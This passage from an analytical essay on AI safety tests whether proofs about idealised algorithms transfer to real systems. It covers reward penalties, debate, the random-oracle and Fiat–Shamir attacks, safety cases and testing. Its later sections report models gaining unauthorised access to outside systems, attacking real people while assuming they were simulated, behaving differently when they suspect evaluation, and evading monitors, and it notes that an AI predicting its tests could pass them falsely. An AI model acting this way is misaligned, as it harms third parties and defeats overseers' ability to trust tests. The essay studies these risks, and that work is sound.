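For example, suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, because of rare, enormous errors. Training could make the model produce responses with a reward above 10,000 once in 1,000 responses instead of once in a trillion. This adds at least 10 to the average reward, and the divergence is about 0.02. If the extra responses have rewards above a million instead, one in 100,000 is enough for the same gain, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. Training can therefore raise the average reward by any amount with almost no penalty. Nearly all of the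 model's responses are the same as before, so it is no more useful than the reference model.

This trick stops working when the tail is lighter. If the reward exceeds t with probability e^(−t), raising the average reward by 10 with the same method requires a divergence of about 10, however large the targeted reward. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, weakening the penalty lets the optimal policy become as useful as we like, provided usefulness has no upper limit.

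They then examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards for tens of thousands of sampled texts looked mostly light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched directly for texts with unusually high rewards. The highest-reward text they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of responses would produce a divergence of about 13, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. They could not search every possible text, but nothing they found was close to the catastrophic case.

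That does not justify the penalty, because the guarantee also requires the errors to be independent, and they probably aren't. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers accurately but is noisy about middling ones. The highest scores will go to middling answers that were overrated by chance, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero. Gao and colleagues had earlier found in experiments that optimising a reward model too hard makes answers worse, and Kwa and colleagues think dependent errors explain this. They conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why training from human feedback works. Premise 3 fails here, because the quantiliser's guarantee depends on a limit for every action, and the penalty has no such limit.

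### A penalty with a guarantee

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, looked for a penalty that does come with a guarantee. They assume that the reward used in training, the *proxy*, has a correlation of r with the true reward in the situations that the reference policy visits. They then prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

Both gains are measured from the reference policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. The χ² divergence depends on the ratio of each situation-action pair's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy. It is the average of this ratio over what the new policy does, minus 1.

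If r = 0.8 and the proxy gain and χ² are both 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. Because χ² averages the probability ratios and not their logarithms, it can rise sharply when a rare action becomes more likely. In the earlier example, where the probability of the response rose from one in a million to 1%, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.08, but χ² is about 100.

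Laidlaw and colleagues compare policies by how often they visit each situation, as well as by their actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, one policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, but the patient's glucose eventually went far outside the healthy range.

They trained policies in five environments and measured the true reward, where higher is better:

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Usual penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
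|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than the policy it started from. In the traffic simulation, for example, the proxy was average speed, and the policy raised it by blocking the slip roads so that cars on the motorway could move freely. The new penalty worked better than the usual one in every case, but only slightly better for the language model, where comparing situations is equivalent to comparing actions.

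These results overstate what a designer could count on. Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the penalty strength that did best on the true reward, which a designer would not have. This is less of a problem for the χ² penalty, which worked well over a wider range of strengths. But the strength the theorem recommends depends on r, which is also unknown. And the algorithm estimates χ² with another neural network, so the proved bound doesn't strictly apply to the policies in the table.

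### Debate and the judge's limited time

A reward model can only be as good as the human judgements it learns from, and people may be unable to judge very complicated work. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, taking turns to make short statements. A human then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The debaters learn by playing against each other, and one wins when the other loses.

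Debate can help a judge who has little time. Suppose Alice claims that 1,024 numbers add up to 5,000, Bob says they don't, and the judge can look at only one number. Alice has to state the sum of each half of the list, and these two sums must add up to 5,000. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two sums must be wrong too. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge looks it up.

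Irving and colleagues describe this advantage using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They treat the judge as an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question. Given one AI's answer and supporting evidence, this judge can settle questions in the class NP, whose positive answers have short proofs that are quick to check, such as a completed sudoku. If two debaters play optimally, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE after seeing only one game between them. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time, such as working out which player can force a win in certain board games.

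In the first experiment, two agents competed to convince a classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. These results were encouraging, but the classifier can check the pixels directly in this task, so a debater can't hide a mistake in a long chain of reasoning.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

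The theorem assumes that the honest debater, Bob, can always tell which part of a false argument is wrong. If he picks the right half only 90% of the time, he gets through all ten rounds without a mistake in just 35% of debates.

Bob's position can be much worse in longer arguments. In December 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose Alice gives an argument with 1,000 steps, each of which looks 99.9% certain. If the steps are independent, the chance that they are all correct is only 37%. Bob may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step fails, and Alice may not know either. If he challenges a step at random, he will almost certainly pick a sound one and lose. The judge can't side with Bob just because he says there must be a flaw somewhere, since Bob could say the same about a long argument that is correct.

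The original theorem also requires too much computation from the honest debater. For a list of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, the judge would need only 100 rounds, but Bob would have to know the sums of about 10³⁰ numbers. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can always win with a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially many. The protocols also cover AI systems that behave partly at random.

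*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, addresses obfuscated arguments. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true, so it no longer has to say exactly where the flaw is. These probabilities only have to be accurate enough that the prover can gain no more than a small amount in each round by exploiting their errors. The proof adds up these amounts over the whole debate.

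This protocol needs stable arguments, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. Alice's argument is not stable, because if each step were 99.99% certain instead of 99.9%, the chance that they are all correct would rise from 37% to 90%. An honest prover therefore has to find an argument that doesn't depend on such small differences, and some true claims may not have one.

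These theorems show that honest debaters have a feasible way to win, but not that training will find it. The argument relies mostly on premise 3 for that. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that programs that learn board games through self-play can be seen as debaters, and takes their success as some evidence that debate could work more widely. KataGo is one of these programs, but its losses to weak adversaries show how far self-play can fall short of the ideal. The rules of Go settle who has won, but if a debater with a similar weakness lost to a false argument, the human judge might have no way of noticing.

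Researchers have nevertheless begun to work out how debate could support a case for deploying an AI system, as in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). The judge would be a person rather than an algorithm, and could misread a short statement or be swayed by how well it is written. The complexity theorems leave out both errors.

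## Proofs in an idealised model: the record in cryptography

The theorems about debate treat a human judge as an algorithm. Cryptographers make a similar simplification when they treat a hash function as a source of pure randomness, and they have had more than thirty years to find out when this goes wrong. Cryptography is also Kosoy's model for how theory could help with AI. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she hopes for proofs that a design is aligned, or at least strongly supported conjectures, like those cryptographers have about their protocols. As an example of an assumption that fails in practice, she notes that a provably secure protocol does not protect someone who uses their birthday as a password.

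### A random function that everyone can consult

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short string of bits, often 256. It is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, and its outputs look random. Proofs about real hash functions are difficult, partly because nobody has a formal definition that covers most of their useful properties.

Bellare and Rogaway (1993), in *Random Oracles are Practical*, proposed an idealised substitute, the *random oracle*. Imagine a machine that flips 256 coins whenever someone gives it a new input, returns the result, and remembers it in case anyone asks again. Everyone can consult the machine, including attackers, but nobody can predict an answer without asking. Their method has four steps:

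1. Define the task, such as signing messages, in a world where everyone has access to the oracle.
2. Design an efficient protocol for it.
3. Prove that the protocol meets the definition.
4. Replace the oracle with a real hash function.

Bellare and Rogaway call the fourth step, the transfer, "heuristic in nature" and say that they trust it from experience. They also warn that standard hash functions of the time needed some modification first, because an attacker might use their internal structure.

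In return, designers get much faster protocols with some kind of proof. One older encryption scheme with a security proof turned each bit of a message into a block of k bits. With k = 2,048, a 1,000-bit message grows to about two million bits. Another scheme turns the same message into only 3,048 bits, and Bellare and Rogaway proved in the random oracle model that it is secure in the same basic sense.

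### Replacing a questioner with a hash function

The Fiat–Shamir transformation, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed in 1986, turns a conversation into a proof that anyone can check later. *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir* illustrates it with a protocol in which Alice shows Bob that she knows a secret number w without revealing it. Everyone knows the numbers g and γ = g^w. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime, which makes it infeasible to compute w from γ.

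1. Alice picks a random number r and sends α = g^r.
2. Bob sends a random challenge c.
3. Alice replies with z = r + cw.
4. Bob checks that g^z = αγ^c.

For example, let the prime be 23, with g = 2, w = 3 and r = 5. Then γ is 8 and α is 9. If Bob's challenge is 4, Alice replies with 17, and both sides of the check equal 18.

If Alice could answer two different challenges for the same α, she could subtract one answer from the other and calculate w. If she does not know w, she can therefore prepare for at most one challenge, and with 2¹²⁸ possible challenges it will almost certainly be the wrong one. This protection depends on Alice sending α before she sees c.

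Fiat and Shamir replaced Bob's choice with c = H(g, γ, α), where H is a hash function. Alice can then write the whole proof alone, and anyone can check it by recomputing the hash. If H is a random oracle, she still can't learn c until she has fixed α. Each new α gives her a fresh random challenge, so she would need around 2¹²⁸ attempts to cheat. According to Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025), David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that the transformation is secure in the random oracle model.

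The protocol's security depends on which values Alice hashes. If she leaves γ out and uses c = H(α), she can pick α and z, compute c, and then solve for a γ that passes the check. She will have a valid proof that she knows the secret behind γ, although she does not. This attack works even with a true random oracle, so an attempt to prove the protocol secure would have exposed it.

### A scheme that no real hash function can make safe

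In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998) asked whether a proof in the model guarantees anything about the real protocol. They took a secure signature scheme and added a rule that makes the signer reveal the secret key in rare circumstances.

In the simplest version, before signing a message m, the signer compares the oracle's answer to m with h(m), where h is a particular hash function. If they match, the signer reveals the key, and otherwise signs as usual. With a random oracle, the chance of a match is 1 in 2²⁵⁶ for each message, so the scheme is as secure as before. But if h replaces the oracle, every message matches and the signer reveals the key.

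A designer could avoid this by choosing a different hash function. Bellare and Rogaway had also excluded such cases by requiring the protocol to be "independent" of the hash function, though they did not define the word. The full construction does not name any hash function. The signer treats the message m as a computer program, runs it with m as input, and compares the result with the oracle's answer to m. A random oracle's answer will almost never match, whatever the program does. When a real hash function replaces the oracle, an attacker can send the program that computes it as the message. The two results then match, and the signer reveals the key.

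Some programs would take the signer too long to run. Canetti and colleagues solved this problem by having the attacker attach a short proof that the two answers match, which the signer can check quickly.

The attack requires only that the real hash function's description be short enough to fit into a message. Bellare and Rogaway had pointed out in 1993 that this makes a real hash function unlike a random one. In Hesse's terms, this difference was already part of the negative analogy, but nobody had shown that it could be critical. Canetti and colleagues also showed that almost any scheme can be modified in this way without becoming less secure in the model.

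The three disagreed so much about what their result implied that they wrote separate conclusions. Canetti called the random oracle a bad abstraction, because security in the model predicts real security poorly. Goldreich thought it useful only as a sanity check that can rule out some bad designs, and advised against publishing such proofs while readers misunderstood them. Halevi said he would much rather see standards built around schemes with these proofs than without them. He considered three possible explanations for the method's success: luck, which he rejected; flaws in some schemes that nobody had found yet; or some unidentified feature, shared by the published schemes, that makes their security in the model carry over to the real world.

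An ordinary cryptographic proof shows that anyone who can break the protocol can also solve a well-studied problem, such as factoring large numbers. Decades of failure to solve the problem then count as evidence that the protocol is secure. Canetti also noted that a proof with a random oracle loses this link, because an attacker might exploit the hash function without solving the hard problem. This affects Kosoy's comparison. She told Petillo that cryptography has conjectures with "very strong evidential support". That describes the hard problems behind ordinary proofs well, and they resemble the assumptions of a theory of AI, but her fallback, reasoning by analogy, is closer to the random oracle.

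### From contrived schemes to one in use

For a long time, the counterexamples seemed to have no practical importance. *The Random Oracle Model*, an undated course note, stresses that nobody had broken a practical protocol that was proved secure in the model and used a good hash function. In the early 2000s researchers constructed interactive proofs that became insecure under Fiat–Shamir, but these too were artificial. Canetti told Quanta Magazine that "nobody in their right mind would design a protocol this way".

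In October 2024 the Ethereum Foundation, an organisation behind the cryptocurrency ether, asked the cryptographer Ron Rothblum to comment on a draft announcement of a bounty for attacking Fiat–Shamir with a popular hash function called Poseidon. Blockchains, the shared ledgers that record cryptocurrency payments, are slow, so outside computers do most of the computations and must supply a proof that each result is correct. Rothblum replied that some contrived protocols were known to fail with every hash function, and was startled to learn that the foundation's cryptographers had not heard of this work. He, Dmitry Khovratovich and Lev Soukhanov then found an attack on a kind of proof system that people were using.

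The system is based on a protocol called GKR, which proves that a program gives a certain output for a secret input. The prover first hashes the program, so that nobody can swap it later. Further hashes determine which steps of the computation the verifier inspects. The attackers wrote a program that includes the code of the hash function. The program can't include its own hash, because adding the hash would change the program, so the attackers supplied the hash as part of the secret input. The program can then compute which steps the verifier will inspect and make those steps look right, even though the claimed output is false.

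An attacker can hide this code in a useful program. In Quanta Magazine's example, a program for grading homework still gives every assignment the right grade, but a student with wrong answers can use it to "prove" that the grade was "correct". Like the 1998 construction, the attack works with any real hash function because the function's code, unlike a random oracle, fits inside a program.

Rothblum and colleagues told Polyhedra, a company that offers a version of the system, about their findings before publishing them in early 2025. The company quickly issued a patch based on their suggestion, and Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev proposed another fix a month later. Both fixes require the program to be less complex than the hash function, so that the program can't contain the function's code.

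This remedy has a precedent in a result by Kobbi Nissim, reported in the 1998 paper. Suppose we fix in advance one relationship between inputs and outputs that must never occur, and this relationship is easy to recognise and rare for random outputs. We can build a function that avoids it if the inputs are short enough compared with the function's description. The function stores a list of random candidate outputs and returns the first one that is not forbidden for the given input. This function is more complex than the test for the relationship it avoids, but it protects against only that relationship. The 2025 fixes require limits on the complexity of an application's programs, which not every application can impose.

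Experts disagreed about how serious the attack was. Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, called it "still highly contrived" and did not expect practical attacks, though he thought the result made general security proofs for Fiat–Shamir impossible. Justin Thaler of Georgetown University doubted that people would choose programs containing the malicious code, since others would probably be more efficient. He worried more about ordinary bugs. OtterSec's *Unfaithful claims* supports this concern, describing ways to make six codebases that use Fiat–Shamir accept false computations. Canetti took the attack more seriously because complex code is hard to audit, and Yogev believed someone could easily use the attack to steal money.

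Later work makes the problem look less isolated. Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, extended the attack to systems in which a program generates the statement to be proved, including variants of two other proof systems, Spartan and Aurora. As in Alice's protocol when she leaves out γ, a cheater can prepare an acceptable proof before the statement is fixed. Fenzi proved that calculating the first challenge from the generated statement, instead of from the program, makes the system as secure as the underlying protocol. The security of that protocol with a real hash function is still an assumption.

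Two of Halevi's explanations now look partly right. Some schemes did have undiscovered flaws, and the flawed schemes all prove statements about programs that an attacker can write. Alice's protocol does not let an attacker supply a program, so the attacks on those schemes do not threaten it. Nobody has proved that all schemes that avoid such statements are safe.

### Hash functions and trained networks

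This record is mostly good, but it gives little direct support to arguments about learning algorithms. Designers build hash functions to look random, and can say exactly what would count as a failure. For a version of the hash function MD5, which has 128-bit outputs, Bellare and Rogaway expected that nobody could find an input that maps to itself, or one whose output has more than 120 ones. Anyone can test such claims, and attackers have spent years trying to disprove them, sometimes successfully. SHA-1, the course note's example of a good hash function, is no longer considered one, and in 2017 researchers published two files with the same SHA-1 hash.

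Neural networks are produced by training, and nobody builds them to be indistinguishable from an idealised agent. Developers often replace a network before outsiders have had years to attack it. Alignment also has no agreed test that would show an attack had succeeded. Attackers did find a weakness in KataGo, but it is an exception because it is public and everyone agrees on what losing a game of Go means.

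The substitution in cryptography is also much smaller. A designer who replaces the oracle leaves the rest of the protocol as it was in the proof, whereas almost everything might change between Kosoy's toy algorithm and its heuristic counterpart. Even replacing just the table in Q-learning with a neural network loses the guarantee of convergence.

The GKR attack may be more relevant to AI than the years of success before it. The malicious program passed inspection because it could calculate what the verifier would check. An AI system that could predict its tests might pass them in the same way, and a proof that assumed unpredictable tests would not apply to it.

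AI researchers could copy from cryptography the way Bellare and Rogaway presented their method. They listed the unproved step separately, which gave other people a specific target to attack. Canetti and colleagues attacked it in theory, Rothblum and colleagues attacked it in a system people used, and Fenzi worked out how to fix some of the problems these attacks exposed. In the theory of tree search, by contrast, an unproved step was hidden inside a published proof for 13 years.

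Even so, users did not always remember the step, although it had been stated openly. By 1998, according to Canetti and colleagues, many people believed that a proof in the model ruled out structural flaws, although Bellare and Rogaway had warned against relying on it too much. *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025), a post on a cryptography blog, warns that ideal models can still make people confident in schemes that are "totally insecure in the real world". The Ethereum Foundation's cryptographers relied on Fiat–Shamir for their blockchain without knowing about the counterexamples. The managers and regulators who would rely on an AI safety argument are likely to know even less about its unproved steps.

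## What an analogy must show to support a safety argument

In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, companies set out the steps of a safety argument in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that AI companies write safety cases and that governments encourage them to. In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and admitted that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation. In November it introduced safety cases as part of the system it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

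### Six conditions

An argument from analogy could be one part of a safety case. Its four premises state what has to be true, but a safety case also has to give a sceptical reader reasons to believe them. For an analogy between an idealised and a heuristic algorithm, that takes six things:

1. The argument names the exact property that it transfers.
2. Developers have measured each of the theorem's assumptions in the real system.
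3. The idealised model has made predictions that could have failed.
4. Someone has bounded the effect of each difference between the two algorithms.
5. The property holds under distribution shift and against adversaries.
6. Developers can detect when the system leaves the range in which the analogy is valid.

Suppose a company wants to run Rainbow in the warehouse robot, and to argue from Orseau and Armstrong's theorem that the robot will not learn to avoid its off-switch. The theorem is about safe interruptibility, which is a narrower property than always letting people switch the robot off. A safely interruptible robot could still knock the switch off the wall because the switch was in the way of a box. "Aligned" is too vague to transfer from a toy agent to a real one, because nobody could tell whether the proof about the toy agent and the claim about the real one concerned the same property.

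The company can check some of the assumptions directly. It can look in its logs to see whether the program records the action the robot was forced to take, which the result with Rainbow depended on. If the robot could fall down a stairwell, the company can fence off the stairwell to make the real system fit the theorem.

Assumptions that everyone takes for granted are more dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, because the first search had missed some transcripts from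 tests with internet access. For months, any safety argument that relied on those tests being isolated would have been wrong. Checking an assumption once may also not be enough, because the curvature of a network's loss can meet the classical stability condition before training and break it soon after training begins.

A successful prediction can raise our confidence in an analogy, and it does so more when we wouldn't have expected the result without the analogy. Suppose we think the analogy is as likely to hold as not, and it implies that the robot will ignore interruptions. If 90% of robots would ignore them anyway, a successful test raises our confidence from 50% to only 53%. If only 5% would, it raises our confidence to 95%. The prediction about Rainbow was fairly informative, since A2C did the opposite on the same grid. For disasters too rare to observe, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg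 (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, suggest testing the model on how often smaller, more common accidents happen, if it predicts that too.

To see how tight a bound on the differences has to be, suppose that in any situation the idealised and the real agent choose differently with probability at most d. The probability that they choose differently at least once in T decisions is then at most Td. If d is 0.001, this bound is 10% for 100 decisions and 100% for 1,000, at which point it guarantees nothing. Keeping the bound to 1% over a million decisions would require a d of one in 100 million. A developer can skip this calculation for differences that the proof of the property doesn't depend on, but has to go through the proof to identify those differences.

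A safety argument needs a separate condition for distribution shift and adversaries because average error rates hide the failures they cause. An error rate of one in a million is reassuring if inputs arrive by chance, but an adversary who finds one of the bad inputs can use it every time, as KataGo's opponents did. Even methods designed for distribution shift can fail under it, as invariant risk minimisation did. AISI's research agenda notes that developers can reduce distribution shift by continuing to train a system while it is in use, but that the resulting guarantee only limits average regret, so single errors could still occur. For the robot, critics can try to refute a claim that covers "any layout of this warehouse and any pattern of interruptions by staff", but a claim that covers "normal use" is too vague to refute.

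No analogy holds everywhere, so developers also need a warning when the system leaves the range where the analogy holds. The robot could stop and call for help if its value estimates went outside the possible range. The check must trigger in time, and the system must then have something safe to do. For AI agents, developers now commonly use another language model to review the agent's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

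A safety case that does not meet one of these conditions can still have some value, but each unmet condition makes it more likely that the proof does not apply to the real system.

### A one-in-a-billion proof with a 5% doubt

Ord and colleagues consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the probability only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, then

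P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a proof about an idealised algorithm limits the chance of a serious failure to one in a billion per task, and we are 95% sure that the proof applies to the real system. If it does not apply, suppose the system fails in 1% of tasks. The probability of failure is then

0.95 × 0.000000001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

or one in 2,000. The proved failure rate contributes about two millionths of this. Improving the proof to one in a trillion would make no noticeable difference, but halving the doubt would halve the risk. The doubt stops dominating only if the system would fail less than about once in 50 million tasks without the proof, and if we knew that, we would hardly need the proof.

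One objection is that a mistake in the argument could equally mean the risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is extremely low, practically any other value is higher. Another objection is that the 5% and the 1% are guesses. Ord and colleagues agree that nobody is likely to have accurate values, but say crude ones are enough. In their example, both probabilities are one in a thousand, and the report's estimate of one in a billion still rises to about one in a million.

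For a learning algorithm, 5% is not a pessimistic guess, because the published convergence proofs of UCT, Adam and AMSGrad all contained errors, and an analogy can fail even if the proof is correct. Ord and colleagues also cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.

Their main case is particle accelerators. Physicists had put the risk that a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory would create a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would mean a 0.3% chance of a flaw. Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw after the collider had been running for five years. The argument relied on the Earth and the stars having survived similar natural collisions, but people could only find themselves on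 a planet that had survived. The corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the collider was apparently safe, but people had relied on an unsound argument to run it.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to court cases about such experiments and reports that one physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No argument is reliable enough to show that the actual risk is that low.

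Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. In 1954 an American nuclear test, Castle Bravo, released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4–8. The designers understood the physics, but their model neglected lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Arguments from idealised algorithms are most exposed to errors in the model. For example, the theorem behind μP leaves out the longer training that larger networks get.

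To remedy this, they recommend adding a further, independent argument. If two independent arguments each have a 5% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 0.25%. The safety assessment for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider combined three such arguments, that any black holes would quickly evaporate, that stable ones would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

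### The case for testing instead

Testing avoids the analogy because it examines the system that people will use, so an overlooked difference between the idealised model and that system can't invalidate the result. If a system fails independently with probability p in each trial, it passes n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is below 5% once p is more than about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

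By this measure, the proof with a 5% doubt is equivalent to about 6,000 clean trials, since 3/6,000 is also one in 2,000. AI developers can easily run that many. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents, it scanned about 481 million transcripts. Testing would need three billion clean trials to reach one in a billion, but the analogy does not reach it either.

Tests and proofs support a safety argument better together than alone. After 3,000 clean trials, the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000, whether or not the proof applies. If the chance that the proof does not apply is only 5%, the risk falls to about one in 20,000. This works only if the tests remain informative when the proof does not apply.

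Kosoy objects to relying on tests because trends can break without warning. She told Petillo that a trend may continue until a phase transition completely changes the system's behaviour, or until developers switch to algorithms that behave differently. Without a theory, she said, people see one step ahead and miss "the cliff that's three steps ahead". The small network that suddenly learned addition modulo 113 is a harmless example of such a sudden change.

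The 3/n rule doesn't address this, since it covers only the tested system in the tested situations. But Kosoy's argument supports a theory of the real system more than it supports an analogy. A toy model can reveal a sudden failure in the real system only if the same failure occurs in the toy model. For example, nobody could have used the theorem about tabular Q-learning to predict the impossible value estimates in Atari agents.

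A newer problem is that models may recognise that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it considers this possibility, and never considers it once deployed. Then only 40,000 of a million clean trials would be evidence of how it behaves in deployment, and the bound would be 25 times weaker.

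A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema calls a model *evaluation-invariant* if it behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. Anthropic's figures suggest that Mythos 5.2 is not fully invariant. In 43% of its audit transcripts, a judge model found that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

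Test awareness also makes failures harder to interpret. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

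A proof has the advantage of holding whatever a model infers about its surroundings. An argument from analogy loses much of this advantage, because the evidence that the proof applies to the model comes from measurements and successful predictions. If the model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, that evidence can mislead people just as safety tests can, and the proof and the tests then fail for the same reason.

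### Guarantees for the algorithm in use

For a few properties, people have theorems about the algorithm they actually run, so they need no analogy. *Randomised smoothing* protects an image classifier against small changes to its input. Instead of classifying an image once, the system adds random noise to thousands of copies, classifies them all and gives the most common answer. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that if a fraction p of all possible noisy copies get the same label, with p above one half, no change to the image smaller than

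R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, R is about 1.16.

The proof works for any classifier, even one that is poorly understood. Shifting the image shifts the distribution of its noisy copies, but the new distribution overlaps the old one. In the worst case, a shift of size r lowers p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than R. The system can only estimate p from a sample, but the chance of overestimating p can be made arbitrarily small.

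The guarantee is narrow. Cohen and colleagues' classifier classified 49% of ImageNet images correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 numbers in an image, alters each number by about a third of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. A small rotation can change an image much more. The theorem also guarantees only that the answer is stable, so a confidently wrong classifier will stay wrong.

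*Differentially private training* limits how much a trained network can reveal about any one training example. Abadi and colleagues introduced the standard version for deep learning in 2016. At each step, the algorithm shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, adds the gradients together and adds random noise. For any two datasets that differ in one example, and any set S of possible trained networks,

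P(result in S with the example) ≤ e^ε · P(result in S without it) + δ

where δ is tiny. The loss does not have to be convex, because the proof needs only the limit on each gradient and the amount of noise. With ε = 1, an event that had a 1% chance without someone's data has at most about a 2.7% chance with it. With ε = 8 the factor is almost 3,000, so for that event the theorem guarantees nothing. Smaller values of ε require more noise, which usually makes the network less accurate. A person who contributed ten examples also has weaker protection than one who contributed one.

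Even here, the code can differ from the algorithm in the theorem. The usual analysis assumes that the algorithm decides at random, independently for each example, whether to include it in a batch, but most software shuffles the data and works through it in order. In 2024 Chua and colleagues showed that this small difference can make the true privacy loss much larger than the figure people report.

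In both methods, designers add noise that they control, so the proof can treat the network as a black box. The quantiliser's limit on harm has the same basis. Such proofs are a better model for safety engineering than a resemblance between two learning algorithms. But they have worked only for properties that amount to insensitivity, for example to a small change in the image or to one training example, and nobody knows how to express alignment in that form.

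### Do negative results transfer more safely?

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, proposes using idealised agents cautiously. He argues that if something is inefficient even for ideal, capable agents, people should avoid it in practice, where agents malfunction, fail to cooperate or are not rational.

In his model, people and AI systems exchange messages about a set of tasks until they approximately agree on each one. He proves that when there are many tasks or agents, no method can always reach agreement efficiently, even if the agents have unlimited computing power. His own procedure takes time proportional to the number of possible states of a task. A task with 100 yes-or-no features has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. For agents with limited computing power, the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of states, and in one demanding version it can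 exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe. He therefore advises developers to restrict an AI system to a small set of tasks, and to train it on human preferences from the start so that it begins with assumptions closer to people's.

A negative result about all algorithms, such as Kosoy's theorem about a pair of environments with traps, applies to every neural network because training and running a network are algorithms. Applying it doesn't require an argument that the network resembles an idealised model.

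But a discouraging theorem has this advantage only if it covers all algorithms. Turner and colleagues' theorem on power-seeking covers only optimal agents, so it did not apply to Rainbow.

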